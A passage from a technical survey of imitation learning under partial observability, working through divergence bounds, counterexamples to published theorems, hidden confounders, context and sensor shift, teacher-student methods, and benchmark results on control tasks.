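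The history is an imitation surrogate, in the previous section's terms, for every reward, because for any given history the average reward is the same under every policy that acts on histories.

The inequality can be loose. The vacuuming and sweeping robots share only the history at the first step, before either has acted, so the TV between their histories is 0.99. The TV between their states is only 0.75. If the learner vacuumed like the expert but also blinked a light at every step, the TV between histories would still be 0.99, although the states would match.

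### A theorem about observations, states and beliefs

Methods for imitation usually compress each history into a summary z, such as the internal state of a recurrent neural network. Rafailov and colleagues justify this in Theorem 1 of their paper. They assume that the summary gives the same state probabilities as the full history, P(s | z) = P(s | h), and that both agents choose their actions from z. Let ρ be the discounted distribution of a variable paired with the action the agent then takes. Their theorem orders three divergences:

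D_f(ρ_L(o, a), ρ_E(o, a)) ≤ D_f(ρ_L(s, a), ρ_E(s, a)) ≤ D_f(ρ_L(z, a), ρ_E(z, a))

The second inequality is the useful one, and it is correct. Since the agents choose actions from z, the action gives no further information about the state once z is known. For either agent,

ρ(s, a) = Σ_z P(s | z) · ρ(z, a)

We can keep the action and draw a state from P(s | z). This procedure is the same for both agents, so it cannot increase the divergence.

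Rafailov and colleagues write out the proof using Jensen's inequality, as in the earlier proof of the data-processing inequality. The proof needs their assumption to make P(s | z) the same for both agents, so that this term cancels from the ratio of the agents' distributions.

For the first inequality, they state that the same reasoning works with the observation channel in place of P(s | z). A small example contradicts this. The environment has one state, and the observation is a fair coin toss, 0 or 1. One agent copies the observation and the other reverses it.

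| Policy | Observation–action pairs | State–action pairs |
|---|---|---|
| a = o | (0, 0) and (1, 1), half each | (s, 0) and (s, 1), half each |
| a = 1 − o | (0, 1) and (1, 0), half each | (s, 0) and (s, 1), half each |

The state–action distributions are identical, so the TV between them is 0, but the observation–action distributions have no pair in common, so their TV is 1. The first inequality therefore fails, since it would require 1 ≤ 0. The second still holds. Both agents need the coin toss to choose their actions, so z must include it, and the TV between the summary–action distributions is also 1.

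The argument fails because an agent chooses its action after seeing the observation. If we know that the action was 1, the observation must have been 1 under the first policy and 0 under the second. The probability of an observation given both the state and the action therefore depends on the policy, so the two agents no longer share a channel.

Without actions, the first inequality holds because it is the ordinary data-processing inequality from states to observations. It also holds if each observation is paired with the action before it, since the new observation depends only on the new state.

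The method of Rafailov and colleagues relies on the second inequality, so the error does not undermine it. But the error matters to an engineer who treats a difference between observation–action pairs as proof of a difference between state–action pairs. In the coin example, both agents get the same return under any reward that depends only on the state and action. *SeMAIL* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) adopts the full chain of inequalities for its method, including the faulty part.

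### What a summary of the history must keep

A good summary can give a tighter bound than the raw history. The belief is one such summary, because it discards details that are irrelevant to the state, such as a blinking light. For the vacuuming and sweeping robots, the total variation distance is 0.75 between states, 0.90 between beliefs and 0.99 between histories.

A learned summary will rarely give the exact belief. Let β(s | z) be any fixed table of state probabilities for each summary. Let ε_L be the average TV between the true belief and β over the learner's own histories, and ε_E the same average for the expert. Writing ζ for the discounted distribution of summaries, we get

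TV(d_L, d_E) ≤ TV(ζ_L, ζ_E) + ε_L + ε_E

The proof replaces the true beliefs with β, which changes each agent's occupancy by at most that agent's ε. The resulting occupancies come from the agents' summaries through the same channel, so by the data-processing inequality they differ by no more than the summaries do.

Suppose the summary for the vacuuming and sweeping robots is just the current picture. The summaries then match perfectly. But given a clean-looking picture, the probability of C is 17/18 for the expert and 1/9 for the learner, and β can contain only one value. For any value between these two, the errors add up to 0.90 × (17/18 − 1/9) = 0.75, which is the whole difference between the state occupancies. Discarding the action record has therefore brought back the original aliasing.

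Training a summary to predict images does not prevent this. Rafailov and colleagues train theirs to reconstruct the current image and to be predictable from the previous summary and action. In the two-bin task, the images do not depend on which bin is open, so a summary that omits this information can still reach the best possible training score. A discriminator that receives only this summary and the current action cannot distinguish the learner from the expert. Rafailov and colleagues assume that the summary is sufficient for the state, but their training objective does not guarantee it.

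Matching summary–action pairs can also work when z does not determine the belief, provided z includes everything that either policy uses to choose its actions. If the pairs then match exactly, the two policies take the same actions with the same probabilities at every z they reach, so their histories match too. In the task with the bins, the picture alone does not meet this condition because the expert's second action depends on its first.

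But the guarantee is much weaker for near matches. If the TV between the pairs is δ, the policies differ by at most 2δ on average, and the bound for cloning then limits the TV between the state occupancies to 2δ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.001, that limit is 0.2. If z determined the belief, the limit would be 0.001.

*Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) calculates the minimum memory a learner needs to reproduce a given expert. In one task, a robot first sees a cue for which side to grasp and another for where to place the object, then waits. The waiting action depends on neither cue, yet the robot has to store both. It needs 2 bits of memory until the grasp, then 1 bit until the placement and 0 bits afterwards. The robot does not have to store a cue that the environment will show again before the robot needs it.

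This memory can be far smaller than the belief. In another task, an early probe identifies an object's mass from up to 512 possibilities, but the expert's choices never depend on the mass. If there are 512 equally likely masses, identifying one takes 9 bits. Li and colleagues prove that the policy doesn't need to store any of those bits during the grasp.

Finding a suitable memory by training is harder than proving that one exists. When Li and colleagues trained on the two-cue task with camera images and a long wait, the memory met their test of sufficiency in only 1 of 16 runs. Adding an objective to predict the expert's future actions, which was phased out before training ended, raised this to 13 of 16.

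Some methods drop information deliberately. If the expert's videos show different passers-by from the learner's, a discriminator can separate the two agents by their backgrounds instead of their behaviour. Wan and colleagues therefore divide the summary into z⁺, which depends on its own past and the agent's actions, and z⁻, which depends only on its own past. The discriminator and the policy receive only z⁺.

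Wan and colleagues justify this by assuming the two parts evolve independently. If z⁻ also has the same distribution for both agents, its probability cancels from the ratio between them, just as P(s | z) did above. The divergence is then the same with or without z⁻.

Something can be outside an agent's control and still matter to the task. Suppose a pedestrian steps in front of a car at a random 10 per cent of time steps. The expert brakes exactly when this happens. The learner also brakes at 10 per cent of steps, but chooses them at random, so it brakes for only one pedestrian in ten. The pedestrian does not respond to the car's actions, so it belongs in z⁻. The car's speed and braking belong in z⁺, and they have the same distribution for both drivers, even over whole episodes.

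Wan and colleagues argue that independence is a reasonable assumption for their tasks because an optimal expert attends only to task-relevant information. They concede that a distractor may sometimes become relevant, and suggest giving the policy a short sequence of the distractor's states. In the driving example, the discriminator would also need these states to penalise the learner for braking at the wrong time. Wan and colleagues contrast their approach with Iso-Dream, an earlier method in which the agent makes decisions by considering future events it cannot control.

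### The cost of comparing long histories

With A possible actions and O possible observations, there are up to (OA)^t histories of t steps. With two actions and two observations, there can be more than a trillion histories of 20 steps. Planning researchers call this the curse of history, because the best action may depend on any part of the history.

The same growth makes it hard to test whether two distributions of histories match. Suppose an expert chooses at random between two equally good actions at each of 40 steps, and a learner copies this policy exactly. There are about 1.1 trillion possible action records. If an engineer collects 1,000 episodes from each agent, the chance that any record appears in both batches is about one in a million. A discriminator with enough capacity can memorise the batches and separate them perfectly, although the policies are identical. The engineer can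 restrict the discriminator, but it may then miss a real difference.

Small errors also accumulate. Suppose the expert always takes the same action after a given history, and the learner deviates with probability 0.01 at each step. After 100 steps, the probability that the learner has deviated at least once is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 0.63. With γ = 0.99, the TV between the discounted histories is about 0.50. For rewards between 0 and 1, the bound allows a return gap of 50 out of 100, even if every deviation is harmless, such as blinking a light.

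### How far a short window suffices

Matching histories is easier if recent observations and actions determine the belief almost as well as the whole history does. The last t steps can then serve as the summary z. How well this works depends on how quickly the influence of older events fades, which the literature calls filter stability.

Golowich and colleagues answer this for channels with κ above zero. They compare the true belief b with an approximate belief b̂, which starts from a uniform guess t steps ago and uses only the actions and observations since then. Their informal theorem for an environment with S states is

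E[Σₛ |b(s) − b̂(s)|] ≤ (1 − κ⁴)^t · S

The average is over the histories a policy produces, and the result holds for any policy and any dynamics. Half of the left-hand side is the average total variation distance between the two beliefs, so it can serve as ε_L or ε_E in the bound for approximate summaries.

The basic argument uses the same chain rule that split the KL divergence into an observation term and a hidden term. When a new observation arrives, the average divergence between the true and the approximate belief falls by exactly the KL divergence between the observation distributions that the two beliefs predict. If κ is above zero, different beliefs predict different observation distributions, so every observation corrects the approximation on average, though a single unlucky one can increase the error. The transitions between observations cannot increase the divergence, by the data-processing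 inequality. This argument gives only a polynomial rate, and proving an exponential rate took a more elaborate one.

For example, with 1,000 states and κ = ½, the informal formula gives a window of 168 steps to keep the average TV between the beliefs at or below 0.01. Since κ above zero requires at least 1,000 possible observations, there are more than 10^554 different windows of this length, even with only two actions.

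The formal theorem includes an unspecified constant, so these figures only illustrate how the window grows. In the key lemma, each step multiplies the error measure by 1 − κ⁴/2^40, which would put the guaranteed window on the order of 10^14 steps. The theorem is valuable because the window grows only with the logarithm of the desired accuracy and of the number of states. Golowich and colleagues also prove another bound in which the window grows as 1/κ² instead of 1/κ⁴, but with the square of the logarithm of the accuracy. They show that no better dependence on κ is possible for that kind of bound.

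This theorem is of limited help for imitation because it requires κ to be above zero, and in that case single observations already limit the difference between states. At κ = ½, the difference between states can be up to only 2 times the difference between single observations, so a window has little to improve. At κ = 0.01, it can be up to 100 times as large, but the window needed under the informal formula is about a billion steps.

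Short windows are more promising when the dynamics make old events irrelevant. Suppose again that dirt under the rug comes back into view with probability ½ at each step. Each further clean-looking picture then halves the odds of hidden dirt. Right after the sweeping robot's dirt disappears, the odds of H against C are 8 to 1. After ten more clean-looking pictures they are 8 to 1,024, so the probability of hidden dirt is below 0.01. For the vacuuming robot it is even lower. A window of a dozen steps therefore either includes the last visible dirt and the action that removed it, or shows only clean-looking pictures, in which case the room is almost certainly clean. This holds even though C and H have identical rows and κ is zero.

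Recent theory often assumes filter stability directly. *Scalable Policy-Based RL Algorithms for POMDPs* (2025) proves that, under a uniform version of the condition, all beliefs that share a recent window are close in TV. *Finite Memory Belief Approximation for Optimal Control* (2026) argues that requiring stability uniformly over all histories is too restrictive. It assumes stability only under the policy in use and proves that the error from truncating the history then falls exponentially with the window's length. This weaker assumption suits imitation, where only the expert's and the learner's policies matter. However, the learner's policy changes during training, so the assumption has to hold for each new version.

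*Model-Based Learning of Near-Optimal Finite-Window Policies in POMDPs* (2026) traces stability to sufficiently noisy observations or to dynamics that mix the states. But noise alone is not enough. If nothing in a room ever changes and the camera always returns a black image, two different starting beliefs stay different forever. The paper concludes that unless such differences fade, guarantees for finite windows seem "hopeless", because important information could be arbitrarily far in the past.

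In the original cleaning task, for example, nothing in the room changes once the dirt has disappeared from view, so a robot that vacuumed and a robot that swept can both wait in front of a tidy floor. After 1,000 such steps, a window of the last 999 is identical for both robots, and only the full history shows which one used the vacuum.

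## When actions are missing or the expert knows more

The guarantee for matched histories assumes that the histories include the actions and that both agents choose their actions based only on those histories. A video of an expert violates the first assumption because it contains no actions. The second fails when the expert sees something the learner never sees. In both cases, the same record can imply different hidden states for the expert and the learner, so even a perfect match does not bound the return gap.

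### What a video leaves out

A video contains only the observations o₀, o₁, …, oₜ. To find how likely a hidden state is given the video, we have to add up all the action sequences that could have produced it:

Pr(sₜ = s, o₀, …, oₜ) = Σ [Πₖ π(aₖ | hₖ)] · W(s, h)

where the sum runs over a₀, …, aₜ₋₁. When the history included the actions, the policy factors multiplied the whole expression and cancelled. Here they differ from one term of the sum to the next, so they stay. Giammarino and colleagues make this point in a remark on their theory: given the observations alone, the belief depends on the policy.

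Take the cleaning robot whose dirt disappears from view equally fast whether it vacuums or sweeps. If it vacuums with probability p at each step, then after a video in which the dirt disappears,

P(clean | video) = p · 17/18 + (1 − p) · 1/9

This is 0.94 for a robot that always vacuums, 0.11 for one that always sweeps and 0.53 for one that tosses a coin to choose between them. All three robots produce the same distribution of videos.

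Giammarino and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that a summary z, computed from the observations alone, gives the same state probabilities as the full history of observations and actions. This is reasonable if the frames show what the robot did, for instance because the vacuum hose is in view, but false if the camera shows only the floor. In practice, they compute z from the three latest frames, and their training objective does not test the assumption.

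### Two theorems about transitions

Let ρ(z, z′) be the discounted distribution of pairs of consecutive summaries. Theorem 1 of Giammarino and colleagues covers rewards that depend on the state and the action and are at most Rmax in size:

|J_E − J_L| ≤ 2·Rmax/(1 − γ) · TV(ρ_L(z, z′), ρ_E(z, z′)) + C

C = 2·Rmax/(1 − γ) · E[TV(P_L(a | z, z′), P_E(a | z, z′))]

C measures how differently the two agents act when they make the same visible transition, averaged over the learner's transitions. It is much like the hidden term that Yang and colleagues found when states are visible and actions are not.

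Nobody can calculate C from a video, because the expert's actions are missing, but an engineer who knows the environment can bound it. Let q be the share of the learner's transitions that more than one action could have produced. The total variation distance inside the average is at most 1 for these transitions and 0 for the rest, so C is at most 2·Rmax·q/(1 − γ), or half that for rewards in [0, Rmax]. With γ = 0.99, rewards between 0 and 1, and q = 0.02, missing actions add at most 2 points to a return gap that could be as large as 100.

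Theorem 2 is wrong as stated. According to the theorem, the same bound holds without C if the reward depends on two consecutive states, R(s, s′), instead of a state and an action. Such rewards are common in robotics, where a designer may reward the distance covered between one step and the next.

### A coin under a cup

Suppose a coin lies under a cup, heads or tails with equal probability. Out of the camera's view, the robot either leaves the coin alone or turns it over, and then the cup comes off. The robot earns a reward of 1 if the coin shows the same side as at the start, and 0 otherwise. In symbols, s₀ is a hidden fair bit, and the action a is 1 if the robot turns the coin over and 0 if it doesn't. The first observation is blank, and the camera then shows s₁ = s₀ XOR a, where XOR gives 0 for equal bits and 1 for different ones.

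| Policy | Videos | Hidden transitions | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the coin (a = 0) | cup → heads or cup → tails, half each | heads → heads or tails → tails | 1 |
| Turn the coin (a = 1) | cup → heads or cup → tails, half each | heads → tails or tails → heads | 0 |

The videos match exactly, so Theorem 2 gives a return gap of 0, but the true gap is 1. The example also satisfies the assumption about summaries. While the cup is on, the odds are even whatever the robot intends to do. Once the cup is off, the picture shows the current state, so knowing the action would add nothing.

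The proof wrongly claims that P(s, s′ | z, z′) does not depend on the policy. To derive this, Giammarino and colleagues start conditioning on the action halfway through the calculation, although the two summaries do not contain it. For example, after "cup, then heads", the coin started as heads if the robot left it and as tails if the robot turned it.

Theorem 2 becomes true if consecutive summaries z and z′ determine the action, provided each new summary depends only on the old one and the new observation. Conditioning on the action as well as on z and z′ then changes nothing, so the hidden pair has the same probabilities under both policies. Giammarino and colleagues state the requirement about actions in a corollary to Theorem 1, where it makes C zero. A camera that could see the robot's fingers under the cup would meet this requirement, but they concede that it is hard to guarantee, which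 is why they turned to Theorem 2.

Without that condition, C has to go back into the bound. In the coin example, the TV distance between the two agents' actions during the first transition is 1, and the first step has a weight of 1 − γ. If the agents act alike afterwards and rewards are between 0 and 1, C is 1/(1 − γ) · (1 − γ) · 1 = 1, which equals the gap.

Rewards that depend on a single state, such as a reward for showing heads, are safe without either repair because the assumption about summaries covers them. Storing the starting side in the later state would not make the original reward safe. The assumption would then fail, because the video alone would provide less information about that state than the video and the action together.

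### The tail light

Restoring the actions does not help if the expert chose them by looking at something outside the record. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a drone filming a highway records the positions and speeds of the cars and how a driver accelerates, but not the tail light of the car in front, which the driver can see.

In the numerical version, the traffic Z and the light L are independent fair bits. The driver's action X earns a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. The correct action is X = 1 when Z and L are equal and X = 0 when they differ, and the driver always chooses it. The drone never sees L, so X looks random in the recordings, and all four combinations of Z and X have probability ¼. A clone that matches the recordings perfectly therefore picks X at random and earns 0.5 on average, while the driver earns 1.

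Every policy that uses only Z earns exactly 0.5, so more data would not help the clone. The total variation distance between the two joint distributions of Z, L and X is 0.5, equal to the loss.

The guarantee for histories relied on a shared table of beliefs, which no longer exists. Only the expert's action is evidence about the light, so after the record "Z = 0, X = 1", the light is certainly 0 if the expert was driving but equally likely to be 0 or 1 if the clone was.

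### When copying the recorded actions is enough

An expert's extra information is sometimes harmless. Zhang and colleagues give an exact test for this, the π-backdoor criterion, which uses a causal diagram of the problem. Let B be a set of recorded variables that the learner's policy may use as inputs. B passes the test if the reward Y is independent of the action X given B once every arrow leaving X is deleted from the diagram.

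Deleting those arrows removes the effects of the action, so any remaining link between X and Y comes from elsewhere, such as a common cause. If B blocks all such links, then for each value b the reward after an action has the same distribution whether the expert chose the action or a policy imposed it. A learner that copies P(x | b) therefore gets

Σ P(b) · P(x | b) · P(y | x, b) = P(y)

where the sum runs over b and x. This is the expert's own distribution of rewards. In the highway example the test fails, because the light affects both X and Y. It would pass with B = {Z} if the light influenced the driver but had no effect on the reward.

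Zhang and colleagues prove that the criterion is necessary as well as sufficient for a policy that has to work in every model consistent with the diagram. When the criterion fails, the recorded probabilities in a particular model may still allow imitation, for instance through an imitation surrogate.

The highway experiment tests a different mistake from the one in the tail-light example. It builds on drone recordings of German motorways, and the light no longer affects the reward directly. The recordings also include W, the braking of a car on the left, which responds to the light and to the weather, a hidden variable that affects the reward. A policy that copied the expert's actions given Z alone had a reward distribution within 0.0018 of the expert's in L1 distance, compared with 0.2937 for a clone that used both Z and W.

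So the clone with more information did much worse, and a small invented example shows how this happens. The light is on half the time and, independently, the road is wet half the time. The expert brakes when the light is on, and the car on the left brakes when the light is on and the road is wet. The reward is 1 for braking on a dry road or not braking on a wet one, so the expert earns ½ on average.

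If the clone ignores the other car, it brakes at random half the time and also earns ½. If it instead copies how often the expert brakes given W, it does worse. When the other car brakes, the road is certainly wet and the clone always brakes, so it earns 0. When the other car does not brake, which has probability ¾, the clone brakes with probability ⅓ and the road is wet with probability ⅓, so the average reward is 4/9. Overall the clone earns ⅓, because using W makes its braking depend on the weather, while the expert's braking was unrelated to it.

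### Ambiguity sets and shifted contexts

In the driving example, the learner lacks the information when it acts. Tennenholtz, Hallak and colleagues (2021), in *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning*, consider a problem that seems easier. Each episode has a fixed context, such as a patient's preferences, which the expert saw and the learner also sees, but which is missing from the recordings of the expert.

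Suppose a care robot hands each patient a cup from the left or the right. Half the patients prefer the left and half prefer the right, and the reward is 1 for the preferred side and 0 for the other. The expert always chooses the preferred side, so the recordings show each side half the time. A robot that always chooses the side the patient does not prefer produces the same recordings.

Tennenholtz and colleagues define the ambiguity set as the deterministic policies whose state–action occupancy, averaged over contexts, matches the expert's. Here it contains both the perfect policy and the worst one. They prove that the learner cannot use the recordings to rule out any member, because for each alternative there is a reward that makes it optimal and the expert's policy suboptimal. As a precaution, the learner can pick a member at random for each episode. If a fraction α of the set is optimal,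 this earns at least α times the best return plus (1 − α) times the lowest return in the set. For the care robot, this lower bound is ½, no more than it would earn by always using the left side.

The danger grows if contexts occur at different rates in the recordings and the learner's environment. Suppose 80 per cent of the recorded patients preferred the left, but only 20 per cent of the robot's own patients do. To match the recordings, the robot must serve 80 per cent of its patients from the left. The only deterministic policy that does so serves every patient from the wrong side and earns 0. Policies that randomise between the sides can also match the recordings, but they earn at most 0.4. The correct policy serves 20 per cent from the left, so its TV from the recordings is 0.6, and a discriminator would penalise it.

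Tennenholtz and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the context does not affect the transitions and there are at least as many contexts as actions, there are two expert policies that the recordings cannot distinguish when the context frequencies are unknown. Each of these policies can be optimal under one reward and the worst possible under another. They also reproduced the failure in a simulated recommender system with 100 expert trajectories and 20 hidden features per user. When the recorded and online user populations were the same, imitation reached the optimal score. The score fell as the populations diverged, and when the online population was the mirror image of the recorded one, the learner ended up with a catastrophic policy even though it did well on its imitation objective.

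Imitation is safer when the reward does not depend on the context, because a learner that matches the recordings then gets the same reward as the expert did in them. Tennenholtz and colleagues conclude that every policy in the ambiguity set is then optimal, even after a shift, provided that every context the learner encounters also occurs in the recordings.

For a match to guarantee the best return, the best average return must also be the same for the recorded patients and the learner's own. Suppose patients of types A and B can stand if the robot helps, patients of type C cannot, and the reward is 1 whenever a patient stands. The recorded patients are 25% A, 25% B and 50% C, and the expert helps A and B, so half of them stand. The learner's patients are 50% A, 40% B and 10% C. If the learner helps only type A, half of its patients stand too, which matches the recordings exactly. It earns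 0.5 on average, but it could earn 0.9 by helping both A and B.

If the learner can observe rewards, the recordings become useful again. Tennenholtz and colleagues reweight whole recorded trajectories to resemble the learner's own mix of contexts, then add a bonus to the true reward for matching them. In most cases across four simulated care tasks, the recordings helped more with reweighting than without it. But this method is reinforcement learning aided by demonstrations, so it does not solve the problem of a missing reward.

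### Contexts that the history reveals

A learner that never sees the context may be able to infer it from its own experience. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* studies this for contexts that stay fixed throughout an episode. In its simplest example, one of five levers is correct in each episode, and the expert knows which one. After each pull, the agent gets a plus or a minus that is sometimes wrong.

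Cloning can fail here even with the full history as input. Suppose the expert pulls the correct lever with probability 0.9 and each of the other four with probability 0.025, and the signal is right 80 per cent of the time. The clone starts with a random lever and gets a minus. In the expert's recordings, a lever that was pulled first and got a minus was still probably correct. The weight for that lever being correct is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, compared with 0.025 × 0.8 = 0.02 for each of the others, so the probability that it is correct is 0.69. But the clone chose its lever at random, so the choice is no evidence of which lever is correct. The weights should be 0.2 and 0.8, which give a probability of only 0.06.

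The clone therefore pulls the same lever again and takes the second pull as further evidence. Practitioners call this latching. Each pull multiplies the odds of this lever against any other by 36, while a minus divides them by only 4. In one of the paper's simulations, the clone was still right only one time in five after 2,000 steps, which is no better than chance. A learner that treated its own actions as uninformative matched the expert.

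The remedy is to train on histories the learner produces, either by asking the expert what to do in them or by comparing them with the expert's histories through adversarial imitation. The paper proves that the learner's average reward per step then approaches the expert's, provided that the history eventually reveals what matters about the context and the learner's matching error vanishes over time. If the learner relies on the expert's corrections and some error remains, the loss also grows with how much reward the learner gives up to recover from a mistake. In the approximate bound for summaries, both error terms disappear once the history determines the context, because the expert's and the learner's beliefs then agree.

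The guarantee applies to the long run. With γ = 0.99, ten steps of trying levers take up about 10 per cent of the discounted time, and the learner never recovers that time. The guarantee also doesn't help with the tail light, which changes from moment to moment and leaves no trace in the record.

### Correcting for different sensors

If the learner's car has a camera that sees the tail light, the light is missing only from the recordings. *Causal Transfer for Imitation Learning and Decision Making under Sensor-shift* (Etesami and Geiger, 2020) distinguishes the demonstrator's sensor, the learner's sensor and the sensor that made the recordings, and assumes that the engineer knows how the three are related.

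Let y be what the demonstrator saw and y′ what the recording shows. The recorded frequencies satisfy

P(a, y′) = Σ P(y′ | y) · P(a, y)

where the sum runs over y. This is the equation for an observation channel again, with pairs of action and reading in place of states. If the channel from y to y′ has independent rows, the engineer can solve for the demonstrator's policy exactly.

Suppose a light is on half the time, the expert brakes whenever it is on, and the recording of the light is correct 80 per cent of the time. The expert then brakes with the light recorded as "on" in 40 per cent of cases and as "off" in 10 per cent. Let u be the share of all cases in which the light is on and the expert brakes, and v the share in which the light is off and the expert brakes. Solving 0.8u + 0.2v = 0.4 and 0.2u + 0.8v = 0.1 gives u = 0.5 and v = 0. Since the light is on in half of all cases, the expert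 brakes every time it is on and never when it is off.

Etesami and Geiger also offer a simpler proxy, which averages the recorded action frequencies over the recordings that a given y could produce. When this light is on, the proxy brakes with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Its KL divergence from the expert is 0.39 nats. Their general bound on this divergence is the information that y gives about the action beyond what y′ gives, which is 0.50 nats here. The proxy is easier to estimate from limited data, but it is not much of an improvement here because it still fails to brake about a third of the time when the light is on.

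If the recording omits the light, the equations fix only the total amount of braking. A driver who brakes when the light is on and one who brakes only when it is off can both satisfy them. In their driving simulation, Etesami and Geiger chose among the remaining policies by adding a criterion for how a car should respond to an indicator light. That is sensible, but it means the choice came from prior knowledge of driving rather than from the demonstrations.

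### Looking before acting

The expert may also never demonstrate the behaviour that the learner needs most. Suppose a tool is in one of two labelled drawers. The expert knows which one and opens it at once. A clone opens a drawer at random and finds the tool half the time. The learner would always find the tool if it read the labels first, but the expert has no reason to read them.

*A Bayesian Solution to the Imitation Gap* (Vuorio et al., 2024) infers a probability distribution over rewards from the demonstrations, then looks for the policy with the highest expected return given what the learner can see. In the drawer example, finding the tool gives a reward of 1, so guessing gives 0.5 on average. If reading the label reduces the reward by 0.1, the learner should read it and get 0.9. If reading reduces the reward by 0.6, the learner should guess, because reading would leave only 0.4.

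The method cannot infer this cost from the demonstrations, because an informed expert would skip the label whenever the cost is above zero. It therefore needs a prior for the cost of exploring. If the designer sets that cost too low, the robot will read labels unnecessarily, and if it is too high, the robot will act like the clone and skip labels it needs to read.

### Past trajectories as instruments

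So far the expert has known more than the learner, but some disturbances are hidden from both. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, use airline prices as an example. Staff who set profit margins know about seasonal demand, which the data omit. Fluctuating operating costs also change the final price, but the staff don't know these costs when they set the margin, and the data omit them too.

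Noise of the second type makes cloning learn the wrong rule. Suppose the recorded state is s = v + u, where v comes from the distant past and u is recent noise with the same variance. The expert's rule is to make the action equal to the state, but u also affects the action, so the recordings contain a = s + u. Ordinary regression of a on s gives a slope of 1.5, because s tends to be high when u is high, so the clone would respond to the state 50% more strongly than the expert's rule does.

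The cure is an instrumental variable, something that influences the state but is unrelated to the noise. Here v serves: when v rises by 1, the state and the action both rise by 1 on average, which gives the correct slope of 1. Shao and colleagues use the history up to k steps ago as the instrument. They assume that the noise adds to the action and that noise k steps apart is independent, and look for a policy π with

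E[aₜ − π(hₜ) | hₜ₋ₖ] = 0

The policy still uses the full history hₜ, so it can infer what the expert knew as far as the history allows. Over T steps, the loss is at most

T² · (c · ε · ν + 2δ)

where ε is the error in solving the equation, ν grows as the instrument weakens, and c describes how strongly a small change in the policy shows through the noise. The remaining term, δ, is an upper limit on the TV between what the expert knew and what the history implies about it. With T = 100 and δ = 0.001, that term alone contributes 20.

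δ vanishes if the expert's extra information is a function of the history. This is a measurability condition like the earlier one for rewards, with the expert's hidden variables in place of the reward and the history in place of the single observation. Seasonal demand might satisfy it after a few weeks of sales. The tail light does not.

The other assumptions are also demanding. Shao and colleagues say that one generally cannot verify k from data, and that the method does not suit fields such as healthcare, where noise rarely just adds to the action. A larger k also weakens the instrument. In their airline simulation, the method did about as well at k = 20 as one that ignored the expert's extra knowledge.

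### Teachers trained for the student's view

When the expert is a trained policy, an engineer can change the expert instead of the learner. Robotics laboratories often train a "teacher" in simulation with access to the full state, then train a "student" with ordinary sensors to copy it. Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026), in *RAIL*, point out that the student can copy the teacher exactly if the teacher's action is independent of the teacher's observation given the student's, meaning that the teacher's actions do not depend on the extra information it sees.

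RAIL enforces this approximately. Two encoders map the teacher's and the student's observations into a shared representation, and training pulls together observations of the same moment and pushes apart those of different moments. Information that only the teacher has does not help match the pairs, so the representation tends to drop it. The teacher then learns its task from the representation alone. The reward signal does not update the encoders, because it would push them to encode the private information again.

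In one test, an agent starts at the centre of a 9 by 9 grid and has to reach a target corner that only the teacher sees. An ordinary teacher goes straight there, and its clone succeeded in 24 per cent of episodes. With RAIL, teacher and student both succeeded every time, because the teacher had learned a route that works without knowing the target. Mammadov and colleagues trained a separate network to guess the target corner from the teacher's representation, and it was right 25.4 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by chance. When they let the reward signal change the encoders, the student's success rate fell to 28 per cent.

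Students trained directly by reinforcement learning also solved the corner task every time, so RAIL's advantage is on harder tasks. In a 3D navigation task, RAIL's student succeeded in 98 per cent of episodes, compared with 78 per cent for direct training. The method needs paired observations from both views and a reward for the teacher, so it cannot use existing recordings of people. Mammadov and colleagues give no formal guarantee that the student can reproduce the teacher's policy.

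A teacher of this type also loses any advantage that depends on the private information. On the highway, a teacher that is not allowed to use the tail light earns 0.5, and so does its student. The imitation gap is then zero, but both drivers respond correctly only half the time.

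## What experiments show about matching frames, representations and sequences

With only three states and two kinds of picture, one can calculate how much the hidden states can differ when the pictures match. This is rarely possible with camera images, so researchers train imitators in simulation and score them on the task's true reward, which the imitators never receive. Most of the experiments below use the DeepMind Control Suite, in which simulated bodies learn to balance, walk or run, or Meta-World, in which a simulated robot arm handles objects.

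### Pixels, beliefs and stacked frames

*Visual Imitation Learning with Patch Rewards* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2023) introduces PatchAIL, a method that matches the pixels themselves. PatchAIL gives a discriminator short runs of video frames without actions. The discriminator separately rates 39 × 39 overlapping patches of the image, each 22 pixels wide, and the average rating is the reward. The method was tested on seven control tasks with 10 expert recordings each. On Walker Walk, three versions of PatchAIL scored between 951 and 960 after a million steps. The expert scored 961, and behaviour cloning, which also had the expert's actions, scored 566. On Cheetah Run, however, a simpler adversarial method with one rating per image scored 791, compared with 691 for the best version of PatchAIL.

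Judging patches separately can also miss a difference that the whole image shows. In the building with two doors, the expert keeps both open or both closed, while the learner always keeps exactly one open. If the doors are more than 22 pixels apart and don't move during an episode, no patch contains both, and the best estimate of the probability that any patch came from the expert is one half. When Liu, He and colleagues shrank the patches to single pixels, the learner failed to find a good policy. Patches 50 pixels wide made training very unstable.

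Based on the theorem discussed earlier, Rafailov and colleagues designed V-MAIL to match learned summaries of the history, paired with actions. It also learns a model of the environment and trains the policy on episodes imagined in that model. They tested it on five visual tasks, with 10 demonstrations each for the driving task and the two locomotion tasks. V-MAIL came close to the expert on four tasks. On the fifth, turning two balls in a robotic hand, it was the only method with any success. In a transfer test, it first trained on standing and running, then learned to walk from 10 demonstrations without acting in the environment again. It reached 92.7 per cent of the expert's return, compared with 26.8 per cent for cloning.

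LAIfO, by Giammarino and colleagues, compares representations of stacked frames and needs no actions. They ran it on 13 control tasks with 100 expert episodes each, and built a version with actions, LAIL, to compare with V-MAIL. Four of the tasks show the range of results:

| Task | Expert | PatchAIL | LAIfO | Cloning (with actions) | V-MAIL (with actions) | LAIL (with actions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
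| Walker Walk | 960 | 955 | 960 | 723 | 939 | 946 |
| Cheetah Run | 900 | 695 | 773 | 106 | 539 | 811 |
| Hopper Hop | 217 | 191 | 206 | 46 | 72 | 208 |
| Quadruped Walk | 970 | 263 | 594 | 337 | 223 | 500 |

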